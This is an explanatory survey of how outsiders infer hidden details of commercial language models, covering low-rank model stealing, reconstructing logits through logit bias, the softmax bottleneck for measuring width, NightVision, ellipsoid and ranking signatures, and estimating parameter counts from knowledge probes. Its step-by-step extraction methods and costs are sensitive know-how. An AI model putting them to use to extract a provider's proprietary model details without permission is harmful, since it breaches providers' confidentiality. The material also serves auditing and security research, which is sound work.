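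An observer who can't recover a model's parameters may still be able to copy what it does. Liu and Moitra (2024), in *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, proved this for a class of language models simple enough to analyse. For each length of opening, a table can list the probability of every possible continuation after every possible opening, with a column for each opening and a row for each continuation. The model has rank *S* if, in each of these tables, *S* columns are enough to build all the others by adding and subtracting multiples of them. At rank 1 all the columns are the same, so the opening has no influence on what follows. The class includes hidden Markov models, an older type of language model that moves at random among hidden states and emits a symbol at each step.

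In Liu and Moitra's setting, the observer sends an opening and receives a random continuation, without any probabilities. Their algorithm produces a copy that, with high confidence, gives any set of texts a probability within a chosen margin of the original's. The number of queries grows polynomially with the model's rank, the vocabulary size, the length of the text and the inverse of the margin. Earlier work by Kakade and colleagues had achieved this only for models that met an extra condition.

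The algorithm stores a small set of openings at each length and represents every other opening as a combination of them. It corrects the estimated probabilities at every step because errors would otherwise multiply with each new token. It does not recover the network's layers or weights, and the theorem does not establish that commercial models have low rank. Liu and Moitra studied low-rank models because transformers are so hard to analyse.

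A large network can also imitate a small one. The simplest way to build such a network is to add units with outgoing weights of zero to the small one. Fefferman's conditions exclude zero weights, but tiny weights work almost as well. If someone adds 1,000 tanh units to the last hidden layer with outgoing weights of about 10⁻¹², the units together change the sum that reaches the output by at most about 10⁻⁹, because each tanh output lies between −1 and 1. By Fefferman's theorem, exact outputs would still distinguish the two networks in principle, but an observer who sees six decimal places generally can't tell them apart. Carlini and colleagues added artificial dimensions to the final layer of GPT-2 Small, which made its width appear to be 1,024 instead of 768.

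Small networks can match large ones on a narrow range of inputs. A ReLU network is linear between its kinks. The digit reader with about 100,000 parameters takes 784 inputs, so within any one linear region a formula with 785 numbers gives exactly the same output. A short program can rewrite "7 October 2026" as "2026-10-07" as reliably as the largest language model. Developers routinely train small models on the outputs of large ones. An observer who compares two models on a single kind of task may therefore find no difference between them, even if one is much larger.

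### Inference from known models

Exact recovery works for every network that meets the stated conditions, but estimates of a commercial model's size usually rely on statistical inference. Researchers measure a property of models whose sizes are known, called a calibration set, and fit a relation between that property and size. They then apply the relation to the hidden model, assuming that it resembles the models in the calibration set.

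Oh et al. (2017) ran an early experiment of this kind in *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks*. They trained 10,000 small networks to read handwritten digits, discarded the inaccurate ones and combined some of the rest into ensembles. The networks varied in 12 properties, including the activation, the number of layers, the parameter count and the training method. Oh et al. then trained another network on the responses of 5,000 of these models to 100 images, to predict the 12 properties of 1,000 unseen models.

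| What the classifier received | Average accuracy, 12 properties | Accuracy for parameter count |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (chance) | 34.9% | 12.5% |
| Likeliest digit only | 39.5% | 19.6% |
| Ranking of all ten digits | 69.7% | 44.1% |
| Probabilities of all ten digits | 73.4% | 41.7% |
| Model outputs for specially designed images | 80.1% | 45.2% |

The most likely digit alone revealed little, probably because accurate models nearly always agree on it. Their rankings of the wrong digits revealed much more. Even so, the classifier chose the right size class less than half the time, with only eight classes to choose from, each twice the size of the one before.

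These results apply to models drawn from the same collection as the training models. Oh and colleagues warn that prediction can become arbitrarily easy if the training set includes the target or a model close to it. If the target used an activation function other than the four in the collection, the classifier would still choose one of those four.

The reliability of an inference also depends on how common the property is. The classifier detected dropout, a training technique that switches off random units, with 94.6% accuracy when both answers counted equally. If it makes errors at the same rate on networks with and without dropout, and only 5% of the networks an observer encounters used dropout, then only 48% of the networks it identifies as using dropout actually did.

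The same limits apply to methods for identifying language models. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) compares a model's one-word answers with those of 94 known models and picks the most likely match, so a model outside the 94 would still be identified as one of them. Parikh also found that Palmyra X5, which the company Writer sells as its own, and Qwen3 235B, an open-weight model, were each other's nearest match. He concludes that the two answer alike, but that this doesn't prove one derives from the other.

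### GPT-4 at temperature zero

A dispute about GPT-4 shows how an inference about architecture can fail. At temperature zero, the software always chooses the token with the highest logit, so the same prompt should produce the same text, but GPT-4's output often varied. An August 2023 blog post, summarised in Best of AI's *Non-determinism in GPT-4 is caused by Sparse MoE* (2023), argued that the output varied because GPT-4 was a mixture of experts.

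The argument starts with batching, in which servers process requests from several customers together. In some mixture-of-experts designs, each expert accepts only a limited number of tokens from a batch. If other customers' tokens fill an expert's places, the model has to process a customer's token differently, and its output may change. The same batch would always give the same results, but a customer who repeats a prompt doesn't get the same batch. As evidence, the post reported that the outputs of GPT-4, and possibly of some GPT-3.5 models, varied substantially more than those of other OpenAI models. Its author suspected that GPT-3.5 Turbo was a mixture of experts too.

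The OpenAI user forum thread *Why the API output is inconsistent even after the temperature is set* already listed this explanation alongside a rival one, rounding error. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of a sum can affect its total. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 equals 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) equals 0.6. A reply in another forum thread, *A question on determinism*, explains that such tiny differences matter when the two most likely tokens are almost tied. Once the model chooses a different token, the rest of the text can diverge.

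This left open why the order of the sums would change between identical requests. In a September 2025 post, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, attributed most of the variation to the size of the batch, which changes with the number of customers using the server (as described by Zhang, 2025, in *Notes & Learnings*). A common view had been that the order depended on which of a chip's many parallel processors finished first (Willison, 2025). LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains how batch size affects the order. Software for running models divides long sums into blocks, and the division depends on the batch size, so a busy server may add the same numbers in a different order from a quiet one. The remedy is to rewrite these operations so that the order doesn't depend on the batch.

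These operations include matrix multiplication, attention and normalisation, which dense models also use, so both dense and mixture-of-experts models should be expected to vary at temperature zero. Suppose that 95% of mixture-of-experts models and 90% of dense models vary when a provider serves them in batches. An observer who sees GPT-4 vary should then raise the probability that it is a mixture of experts from, say, 50% to only 51%.

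The finding that GPT-4 varied more than other models is better evidence, but an observer would first need to know how much dense and mixture-of-experts models vary on similar hardware under similar load. Without that comparison, the extra variation could come from heavier traffic, different server software or more frequent near-ties between tokens. Parikh cites a test in which Qwen3 235B gave 80 different responses to 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero, but that model is a mixture of experts, so the result doesn't show how much a dense model would vary.

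The 2023 post's explanation may still be correct for GPT-4, whose architecture OpenAI has not published. A better test would keep the batch size fixed and change only the text of the other requests in the batch. That text should make no difference in a dense model, but in a mixture of experts it can affect how the experts process a customer's tokens. Researchers can run this test with open-weight models on their own servers, but customers of a commercial API can't, because the provider decides which requests share a batch.

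## Reading a model's width from token probabilities

A model's width is the length of the vector that represents each token inside it. A narrow model can't produce all the combinations of token probabilities that a wide one can, so an observer who sees enough probabilities can estimate the width by counting how many independent ways they vary. This evidence is clearer than the variation across repeated requests, which couldn't settle whether GPT-4 is a mixture of experts because dense models can vary in the same way.

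### The softmax bottleneck

The limit comes from the step that produces the logits, *z* = *Wh*. With a vocabulary of *v* tokens and a width of *d*, the output matrix *W* has *v* rows but only *d* columns. Multiplying it by the final vector *h* amounts to adding up its columns, each in the amount that one entry of *h* specifies:

*z* = *h*₁*w*₁ + *h*₂*w*₂ + … (one term for each of the *d* columns)

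For every prompt, the list of logits is a mixture of the same *d* columns, and only the amounts change. However many prompts an observer sends, the lists therefore span at most *d* dimensions. Researchers call this limit the softmax bottleneck. In the largest LLaMA model, 8,192 numbers determine all 32,000 logits.

A toy model with five tokens and a width of 2 shows how this works. The table gives each token's row of *W* and its logits for three prompts.

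| Token | Row of *W* | Prompt 1, *h* = (1, 2) | Prompt 2, *h* = (3, 1) | Prompt 3, *h* = (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| D | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| E | (−1, 1) | 1 | −2 | −3 |

An observer who sees only the logits can work out the width. The logits for prompts 1 and 2 aren't multiples of each other, so the model has at least two dimensions. Prompt 3 doesn't reveal a third, because each of its logits equals the one for prompt 2 minus the one for prompt 1. The observer can also use the first two responses to predict missing logits. If a fourth prompt gives A a logit of 4 and B a logit of 3, the only combination of the first two responses that fits is their sum, so the logits of C, D and E must be 7, 5 and −1.

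The rank of the matrix of logits is the number of responses an observer needs before they can predict all the others. Carlini and colleagues showed that the rank never exceeds the model's width. It equals the width if *W* has no redundant columns and the prompts are varied enough for *h* to use all *d* dimensions.

APIs report log-probabilities instead of logits, but this makes little difference. A log-probability is the logit minus a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, and the constant is the same for every token in a list. For prompt 1 it is about 3.52, so A's logit of 1 becomes a log-probability of −2.52. Subtracting each list's average from its entries removes the constant. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) proves that the limit of *d* dimensions applies to probabilities as well as logits.

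### Counting dimensions in rounded numbers

Servers round numbers during computation, often to 16 bits or fewer, so real responses are never exact mixtures of one another. If rounding changed D's logit for prompt 3 from 5 to 5.01, the third response would no longer equal the second minus the first, and an exact test would give a width of 3 for the toy model.

Singular values solve this problem. They measure how far a set of data extends in each of several perpendicular directions, starting with the largest. For the three exact responses in the table, the singular values are 9.49, 4.47 and 0, so two directions contain all the data. Rounding error raises the last value to about 0.0035. The first singular value is about twice the second, but the second is more than a thousand times the third, so the observer can conclude that two dimensions are real and the third is noise. Carlini and colleagues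 likewise look for the largest ratio between neighbouring singular values.

To find the width of a model with *d* dimensions, the observer needs more than *d* responses and the log-probabilities of more than *d* tokens in each. Carlini and colleagues illustrate this with Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048. The number of dimensions they counted rose by one with each response until it reached 2,048, then stayed there no matter how many more responses they collected.

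The researchers tested the method on six open models. It gave the exact width for Pythia-6.9B and two LLaMA models, and was one too low for Pythia-1.4B and GPT-2 XL. For GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model with a width of 768, it gave 757. To find out why, the researchers examined the model's final vectors for 10,000 prompts. At the default precision, these vectors spanned only 757 dimensions. In 64-bit arithmetic all 768 appeared, but about a dozen were far weaker than the rest, and rounding had hidden them. The method therefore counts the dimensions a model noticeably uses, which can be slightly fewer than its full width.

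### OpenAI's models in 2024

No commercial API returned complete lists of logits. In early 2024, OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let users add a logit bias of up to 100 to chosen tokens, which was enough to reconstruct the full list.

Suppose the toy model's API lists only the two most likely tokens. For prompt 1 these are C and B, so D is hidden. The user adds a bias of 10 to D and sends the prompt again. The list now shows D at −0.0015 and C at −7.0015. D leads C by 7 with a bias of 10, so its original logit is 3 below C's. Repeating this for every token gives all the logits relative to C's, and only these differences affect the probabilities.

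With five tokens listed, a user can raise four per request and keep one as the reference. Measuring a full vocabulary of 100,000 tokens then takes 25,000 requests per prompt, but finding the width requires only slightly more than *d* tokens. Finlayson and colleagues point out that, because of the bottleneck, a user who already has *d* complete responses can measure *d* tokens of a new one and calculate the others, as with the fourth prompt to the toy model. For a width of 4,096, that takes about 1,000 requests instead of 25,000.

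Even a list of one token is enough if the user can apply a bias. Lowering a hidden token's logit by 1 makes the most likely token slightly more probable, by an amount that depends on the hidden token's probability. If that probability is 10%, the most likely token's log-probability rises by 0.065. Carlini and colleagues worked out the formula but found that this version gives only about 6 accurate bits per logit, compared with 23 for the version with five tokens.

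With OpenAI's permission, researchers measured the widths of five of its models. Ada had a width of 1,024, babbage 2,048 and babbage-002, a later model, 1,536. Each measurement cost $1 or $2. Recovering the output matrix too, apart from an ambiguity that no outputs can resolve, cost $4 for ada and $12 for babbage. The other two models were versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which powered ChatGPT at the time, and measuring their widths cost $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right but asked the researchers not to publish the two for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

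The same data also revealed a smaller design choice, the form of normalisation a model uses. LayerNorm subtracts a vector's average before rescaling it, which removes one dimension. The model usually restores that dimension by adding a constant afterwards. If the observer subtracts the average response from every response, the constant cancels out and the measured width falls by one. RMSNorm, the main alternative, doesn't subtract the average, so the width stays the same. Carlini and colleagues found the drop in ada and babbage. They had expected it because these models inherited most of their design from GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm.

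### The width of GPT-3.5 Turbo

Finlayson and colleagues independently studied another version of GPT-3.5 Turbo in February 2024, without OpenAI's confirmation. The API made their work harder by returning any of several slightly different sets of probabilities for the same request, perhaps because copies of the model ran on different hardware. The researchers applied no bias to the two most likely tokens and used the gap between those tokens' log-probabilities to identify which set the API had returned.

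The researchers collected nearly 6,000 complete responses and found that the singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They still estimated the width at 4,096, arguing that designers traditionally choose powers of two and that corrupted responses can only add dimensions. For example, 504 corrupted responses would make a model with a width of 4,096 appear to have a width of 4,600.

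The measurement is better evidence for a ceiling of about 4,650 than for a width of 4,096. OpenAI's babbage-002 has a width of 1,536, which isn't a power of two. Many widths are multiples of 128, and one such multiple, 4,608, falls inside the measured range. The researchers also had no direct evidence of 504 corrupted responses. In a paper the following year, they used 4,650 as an upper limit on this model's width.

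Even an exact width would not give the parameter count, which also depends on the number of layers and what they contain. For a dense model with width *d* and the proportions of Llama 3 8B, Ellis and colleagues' formula gives about 13*d*² parameters per layer. At a width of 4,096, that is about 218 million per layer, or about 7 billion for 32 layers and 14 billion for 64. Finlayson and colleagues thought GPT-3.5 Turbo probably used about 7 billion parameters per token, because most known models with a width of 4,096 are about that size and unusually wide or narrow models often perform worse.

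They added that the total parameter count could be much higher if GPT-3.5 Turbo is a mixture of experts, since experts add parameters without adding width. Two of the open models that Ellis and colleagues tested, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 30B-A3B, have a width of 2,048. The Llama model has 1.24 billion parameters, while the Qwen3 model, a mixture of experts, has 30.5 billion, about 25 times as many. Comparing widths therefore works best between models that an observer already knows are similar in design.

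### Using only the token that the model picks

OpenAI and Google restricted their APIs after the 2024 experiments. In July 2026, Ellis and colleagues published NightVision, a method for APIs that report only the log-probability of the generated token. It finds the width from these log-probabilities alone, and also uses timing to estimate depth and parameter count.

Without logit bias, an observer learns a token's log-probability only when the model happens to pick that token. To compare prompts, the observer needs log-probabilities for the same tokens after every prompt. Ellis and colleagues therefore search for a set of tokens that many prompts have in common, a method they call common-set prompting.

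Ordinary prompts are unsuitable because the model puts most of the probability on a few tokens. For one prompt with a predictable continuation, the 100 most likely tokens had 95% of the probability, and 34% even at a temperature of 2. The researchers therefore used strings of five random characters from sets such as emoji, Hebrew, Braille and mathematical symbols. Such a string probably never appeared in the model's training data, so the model has little basis for predicting the next token. A search program then changed one character at a time and kept the strings that gave the most likely token the lowest probability. For one of the resulting prompts, the 100 most likely tokens had only 14% of the probability at a temperature of 2.

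They sent 20,000 of these prompts up to a million times each. Their program put the log-probabilities in a table with a row for each prompt and a column for each token, leaving a gap where a token had not appeared. It then repeatedly deleted the row or column with the highest proportion of gaps until no gaps remained. The smaller table must have at least *d* rows and *d* columns, or the observer can't see all *d* dimensions.

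Reading the width from this table is harder than in the earlier experiments, because the singular values decline gradually instead of dropping suddenly at *d*. NightVision looks for the sharpest bend in a transformed version of the curve and rounds the answer up to a multiple of 128. The rounding makes some estimates look more precise than they are. For a model of width 4,096, any raw estimate above 3,968 and up to 4,096 counts as exact.

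### NightVision's accuracy and cost

Ellis and colleagues tested NightVision on 32 open models with 135 million to 30 billion parameters. The estimated width was off by 23% on average. It was exact for four models, within 10% for another eight, and off by more than 10% for the other 20. For a model with a width of 4,096, an error of 23% is about 940 dimensions.

The average error in the same paper depends on which models are included. The 23% average includes many small models, whose widths are easier to find. In a group that leaves out the small dense models, the average error was about 40%, and for the hardest dense models from the Llama, Granite and Qwen families it was between 49% and 64%. For mixture-of-experts models, the average error was only 9%. The researchers suspect this is because fewer parameters process each token, so the pattern emerges from less data.

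The researchers think the large errors may come from too little data. Measuring a wide model requires a large set of common tokens, and even a million samples per prompt may not produce one. If the set is too small, the table contains only some of the model's dimensions, and the estimate is too low. NightVision searched for the bend only between 1,655 and 3,077, so it could not have found Llama 3.1 8B's width of 4,096.

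None of the 32 models was wider than 4,096, and the largest LLaMA model of 2023 already had twice that width. NightVision would probably underestimate the width of a flagship model that wide unless the observer collected far more samples, so the 23% average doesn't show how accurate the method would be on such a model.

The samples are also expensive. Ellis and colleagues give a median of about 400 billion tokens per model, which comes to $400,000 at an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, or about $3.2 million at GPT-6.2 Astra's input price of $8 per million. In their comparison with the logit-bias method for APIs that list one token, NightVision used between 12 and 190 times as many tokens for the 23 models and settings where it came within 30% of the true width.

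Most of these tokens carry no information about the model. The maximum budget was about 800 billion tokens for 20 billion requests, or 40 tokens per request, and about 31 of those were a standard preamble that the software adds. The bill would be lower with a provider that charges less for repeated text, but the number of requests would be the same. The median is about 10 billion requests, which would take nearly four months at 1,000 per second.

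Ellis and colleagues ran all the models themselves and did not test a commercial API. They turned reasoning off in the Qwen models that offer it, so each sample came directly from the model's next-token probabilities. A model that reasons before every answer would write different hidden text each time, and its first visible token would depend on that text as well as on the prompt. Log-probabilities from repeated requests would no longer belong in the same row of the table. GPT-6 Astra always reasons and doesn't accept a temperature setting, so NightVision in its present form probably wouldn't work on it.

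### Recognising a model by its possible outputs

The bottleneck can also identify a model, because two models with the same width almost never have the same limits on their outputs. In every response from the toy model, C's logit is the sum of A's and B's. A list of logits in which A has 4, B has 3 and C has 6 therefore didn't come from that model.

Researchers call such a pattern a signature. Finlayson and colleagues tested the idea in 2024 with copies of one small Pythia model saved at different points in its training. An output from one copy matched only that copy's signature, not those of the copies saved just before and after it. An auditor who has a complete list of log-probabilities for one token can therefore check which model produced the list without knowing the prompt.

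The signature can also show what a provider has changed. If the logits for a prompt change but the signature doesn't, the provider may have changed its hidden instructions or retrained only part of the model. If the signature changes too, the output matrix has changed. A matching signature is strong evidence that two services run the same model, but a mismatch proves little, because slight retraining is enough to change the signature.

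Anyone with *d* responses can easily forge this kind of signature by mixing them into a new list that satisfies the same relations. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) identifies a pattern that is much harder to copy. Nearly all current models normalise the final vector to a fixed length, then stretch and shift it using *W* and some learned adjustments. Vectors of a fixed length lie on a sphere, and the stretching turns that sphere into an ellipsoid, a higher-dimensional ellipse.

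In the toy model, A's logit is *h*₁ and B's is *h*₂. If normalisation fixed the length of *h* at 5, the squares of these two logits would always add up to 25. Logits of 4 and 3 would be possible, but 4 and 2 would not, even if a forger correctly calculated the other three logits from those two.

The researchers tested this on four open models. They first altered each model's outputs to satisfy the linear relations of the others, as a forger could. The altered outputs were still closer to their own model's ellipsoid than to any other by several orders of magnitude.

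A forger would need about *d*²/2 responses to recover the ellipsoid. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that collecting them would cost $1,056 for babbage-002 and about $151,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo at September 2025 prices. Calculating the ellipsoid from the responses is an even bigger obstacle, because doubling the width multiplies the computing time by 64. The researchers extrapolate from widths of at most 256 to estimate that the calculation would take thousands of years for a typical model with 70 billion parameters, though they warn against taking this figure too seriously. They know of no faster way to produce a convincing forgery but haven't proved that none exists.

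Finlayson and colleagues suggest that a provider could give its ellipsoid to a trusted third party, who could settle disputes over whether the provider's model had produced a harmful response. A dishonest user could still join genuine outputs from different responses, so a match for each token wouldn't prove that the whole text was genuine. The scheme also requires log-probabilities, and in 2025 the researchers wrote that OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that still offered them, and only for a handful of models. Ellis and colleagues assume that most providers report at least one log-probability per token. If Finlayson and colleagues are right, NightVision can be used on few commercial models.

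### Width from rankings alone

An API that hides the probabilities may still reveal the model's width. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026) studies APIs that reveal only the order of the tokens, from most to least likely. A model's width limits how many orders it can produce. For example, a model with a width of 2 can produce at most 20 of the 120 possible orders of five tokens. With real vocabularies, models can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible orders.

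The researchers took 100 complete rankings from a Pythia model with 70 million parameters and a width of 512. After one more training step, which changed no weight by more than about 0.0001, the model could no longer produce any of them. They also proved that finding an output matrix that fits a given set of rankings is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case quickly. The proof concerns the hardest cases and doesn't show that a typical forgery would be difficult, but their own attempts failed. When they tried to copy a small random matrix from its rankings, they usually couldn't fit more than 50. A copy that fit 48 couldn't produce any of 2,000 further rankings from the original.

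Rankings are hard to forge, but they still reveal the width. If an observer replaces each log-probability with the token's rank, the singular values again drop sharply after the *d*th. The mathematical argument assumes that the final vectors follow a bell curve and that every token's logit varies by about the same amount. The first assumption holds only roughly for real models, but the method still recovered an approximate output matrix from the Pythia model.

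If an API lets users ban tokens, they can work out how the model ranks its vocabulary even when the API doesn't list the ranking. They ask for the most likely token, ban it, and repeat this through the vocabulary. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues proposed replacing logit bias with a list of banned tokens, which would have blocked their own attack.

Short rankings reveal much less. When the researchers cut 100 of the Pythia model's rankings to the first 370 tokens, a nearly identical model trained on slightly different data could not have produced half of them. The researchers needed rankings of about 16,000 tokens to recover the Pythia model's output matrix more accurately than by using the other model's matrix in its place. Finlayson and colleagues therefore suggest that a provider could publish rankings long enough to identify its model but too short to expose its weights. They propose a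 limit of *d* tokens, though a provider that adopted it would reveal its model's width.

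## Estimating size from what a model knows

A user can roughly estimate a model's parameter count from its score on questions about obscure people and places, because large models can answer some that small ones can't. This is more direct evidence than the model's width, which doesn't determine the parameter count. It also requires only the model's text, whereas many APIs no longer return the numbers that would reveal the width.

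### Why facts take up space

A model that has learned how to multiply can find the product of two numbers that never appeared together in its training data. No such method gives the year Hunan Normal University opened (1938), so a model can reliably give that year only if its parameters contain it in some form.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) measures, in bits, how much information a model must store to know such a fact. If an institution could date from any year between 1500 and 2025, there are about 500 possibilities, and specifying one takes about 9 bits. General knowledge can narrow the range, since most universities are fairly recent, but it can't supply the exact year.

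A parameter can hold only a limited number of bits. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) reports that models trained on large sets of artificial facts stored at most about 2 bits per parameter, even when each parameter occupied 8 bits of memory. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which the paper estimates is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. A later estimate by Morris and colleagues is about 3.6 bits per parameter.

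Dividing the number of bits of facts a model has stored by the number of bits each parameter can hold gives the model's minimum size. A model that has stored 10 billion bits of facts needs at least 5 billion parameters if each holds 2 bits, or 2.8 billion if each holds 3.6 bits.

Nobody can list everything a model knows, and a test covers far too little to set a useful minimum on the model's size. The answers to 1,400 questions at 9 bits each come to 12,600 bits, which would fit in 6,300 parameters. The test is informative only as a sample. A model that knows half of the obscure facts on a list presumably knows a similar share of millions of other facts like them, and a user can estimate its parameter count by comparing it with models of known size that score about the same.

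The storage argument explains why knowledge should grow with size, and it gives a minimum size for a model. The estimates themselves come from a statistical fit, which can be too high. For example, Li's fit gives about 490 billion parameters for NVIDIA's Nemotron-70B, which has 70 billion.

The fit uses the logarithm of size because facts vary widely in how often they appear in training data. Small models retain the common ones, and larger models also retain rarer ones. For questions of a given obscurity, accuracy stays near zero in small models, rises steeply over some range of sizes and then levels off. Averaging several of these curves, each of which rises steeply at a different size, produces a nearly straight line against the logarithm of the parameter count.

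### A test in seven tiers

Bojie Li, the chief scientist of Pine AI, published the first version of his test in April 2026. It has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200. GPT-5 wrote 401 of them, nearly all for the easier tiers, because a model can't write questions about facts it doesn't know. Another 557 come from Wikidata, a public database, and 345 are about computer scientists. The remaining 97 are mostly handwritten.

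Li sorted the questions by giving them to six models of increasing strength. Each question went into the tier of the weakest model that answered it correctly, and questions that all six missed went into a seventh tier. Li discarded questions that a weaker model got right and a stronger one missed, because these were usually ambiguous.

| Tier | Weakest model to answer correctly | Example |
|---|---|---|
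| 1 | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Capital of Norway |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5 7B | Composer of the *Enigma Variations* |
| 3 | Qwen 3 32B | Founding year of Hunan Normal University |
| 4 | Qwen 3 235B | Research field of Peter Druschel |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5 (about 1 trillion parameters) | Founding year of Eliot, Maine |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (size undisclosed) | Research field of Jeffrey Helt |
| 7 | None | Country of Tadekho Hill |

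Another model marks the answers. For full credit on a question about a scientist, the tested model must name the person's field and a paper, system, institution or co-author, because it could guess a popular field without having heard of the person. The wrong answers are also evidence of which models share an ancestor.

In the first version, a correct answer scored 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −1. Li averaged the scores within each tier and then across the seven tiers. With 89 open-weight models, he obtained this line:

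accuracy = 0.147 × log₁₀(parameters in billions) + 0.132

To estimate a closed model's size, an observer solves the equation for the parameter count. A score of 0.60 gives a logarithm of (0.60 − 0.132)/0.147, or about 3.18, which corresponds to 1.5 trillion parameters. A score 0.05 higher multiplies the estimate by 10^(0.05/0.147), or about 2.2, and gives 3.3 trillion. A perfect score would imply about 800 trillion.

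The line fitted the open models well, with an *R*² (the share of the variation in scores it accounts for) of 0.917. For GPT-5.5, it gave an estimate of about 9.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 3.2 to 29 trillion. That estimate circulated widely on social media.

### What the first version got wrong

Two independent researchers reran Li's code and found that it set every negative tier score to zero, although in the paper, tier scores could be negative. A tier's score would be negative if a model gave more wrong answers than right ones.

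Suppose a small model answers 20 of a tier's 200 questions correctly, gets 100 wrong and declines the other 80. Its score should be (20 − 100)/200, or −0.40, but the code recorded 0. Small models guess more than large ones, so this floor raised their scores the most and made the line flatter. On a flatter line, the same difference in score corresponds to a larger difference in size.

The reviewers also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong. Most asked about a researcher who shared a name with someone else. One asked for the highest peak in Bangladesh, but newer surveys contradict the answer key. The reviewers removed these questions and the floor, then refitted the line. Sizes in the table are in billions of parameters.

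| Model | True size | First version | After both corrections | 90% interval after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 671 | 589 | 564 | 99 to 3,215 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1,040 | 3,121 | 680 | 119 to 3,878 |
| GPT-5.5 | undisclosed | 9,659 | 1,458 | 256 to 8,311 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | undisclosed | 40,794 | 4,653 | 816 to 26,522 |

Most of the change in GPT-5.5's estimated size came from removing the floor. For the version without extra reasoning, that alone lowered the estimate from 8.8 trillion to 1.9 trillion parameters.

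The corrected figures aren't necessarily more accurate. The corrected line fits the open models less well, with an *R*² of 0.815, and its interval extends by a factor of 5.7 in each direction instead of 3. Using a floor isn't wrong in itself, since any scoring rule is a choice. The reviewers took the drop as evidence that the method's results for closed models depend too much on choices the data can't settle, and they did not regard 1.5 trillion as a confident estimate of GPT-5.5's size.

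The relation between knowledge and size among open models still held after the check, as did the finding that newer open models contain no more knowledge than older ones of the same size. Li accepted the criticism and said that software agents had produced the paper, code and questions in about four days, with no outside review before publication. He concluded that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

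### The revised estimates

In the July 2026 revision, Li drops the penalty for wrong answers. A model's score is now essentially the share of questions it answers correctly, averaged over the tiers, so no tier can have a negative score and the floor makes no difference. Li also removed 89 questions and used 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. The new line is:

accuracy = 0.159 × log₁₀(parameters in billions) + 0.242

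The line's *R*² is 0.910. To test the line, Li left out one open model at a time, fitted it to the others and estimated the missing model's size. The median error was a factor of 1.48. Of the 93 estimates, 72% were within a factor of two of the true size and 86% within a factor of three. The 90% interval extends by a factor of about 3.2 in each direction, so its upper end is about ten times its lower end.

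| Model | Score | Estimated parameters | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 4.7 trillion | 1.5 to 15.1 trillion |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.5% | 3.5 trillion | 1.1 to 11.2 trillion |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5% | 3.0 trillion | 0.9 to 9.6 trillion |
| GPT-4.1 | 77.2% | 2.2 trillion | 0.7 to 6.9 trillion |
| Grok-4 | 76.6% | 2.0 trillion | 0.6 to 6.3 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 75.1% | 1.6 trillion | 0.5 to 5.1 trillion |
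| GPT-5.4 | 72.3% | 1.1 trillion | 0.3 to 3.4 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 0.24 trillion | 0.07 to 0.75 trillion |

The Memo's *Special edition* (2025) quotes xAI's chief executive as saying that Grok-3 and Grok-4 are based on a model with 3 trillion parameters. Li's estimate for each is about 2 trillion, too low by a factor of about 1.5. This is encouraging, but the estimate's interval is so wide that almost any plausible size would have fallen inside it.

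The largest estimates are the least certain. Only a few of the open models have a trillion parameters or more, and the largest has 1.6 trillion, so the estimates for GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 depend on extending the line beyond the data.

The scoring rule also affects which model looks larger. With no penalty for wrong answers, GPT-4.1 is estimated at 2.2 trillion parameters and Claude Opus 4.7, run without extra reasoning, at 538 billion. With a one-point penalty, both are estimated at 1.2 trillion, and with a two-point penalty, the estimate for Opus 4.7 is slightly larger. This happens because GPT-4.1 almost always guesses when it doesn't know, while Opus 4.7 often declines to answer, so a penalty lowers the estimate for GPT-4.1 and raises the one for Opus 4.7.

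The open models can't show which rule is right, because *R*² stays between 0.91 and 0.94 for all these penalties when the floor is in place. Li chose to apply no penalty because that leaves nothing to adjust. This protects against tuning the method toward a desired answer but doesn't make the estimates more accurate.

For mixture-of-experts models, the score correlates better with the total number of parameters than with the number active for each token. Across 41 open models of this type, *R*² is 0.67 for total parameters and 0.41 for active ones. This is expected from the storage argument, since an expert can hold facts that the model uses only occasionally.

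Part of the gap comes from the choice of models, though. Most of the open models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, and such a narrow range makes any relation harder to see. In the first version, the median error was a factor of 1.49 using total parameters and 1.69 using active parameters, a much smaller difference than the *R*² values suggest.

### Benchmarks and the densing law

Researchers had estimated size from test scores long before Li. In 2021 Leo Gao of EleutherAI, an open research group, compared the benchmark scores of four models on OpenAI's API with published scores for GPT-3 models of various sizes. In a blog post, *On the Sizes of OpenAI API Models*, he matched ada to the version with 350 million parameters, babbage to 1.3 billion, curie to 6.7 billion and davinci to 175 billion. OpenAI later confirmed the widths of ada and babbage, which match those of the GPT-3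 models Gao had picked.

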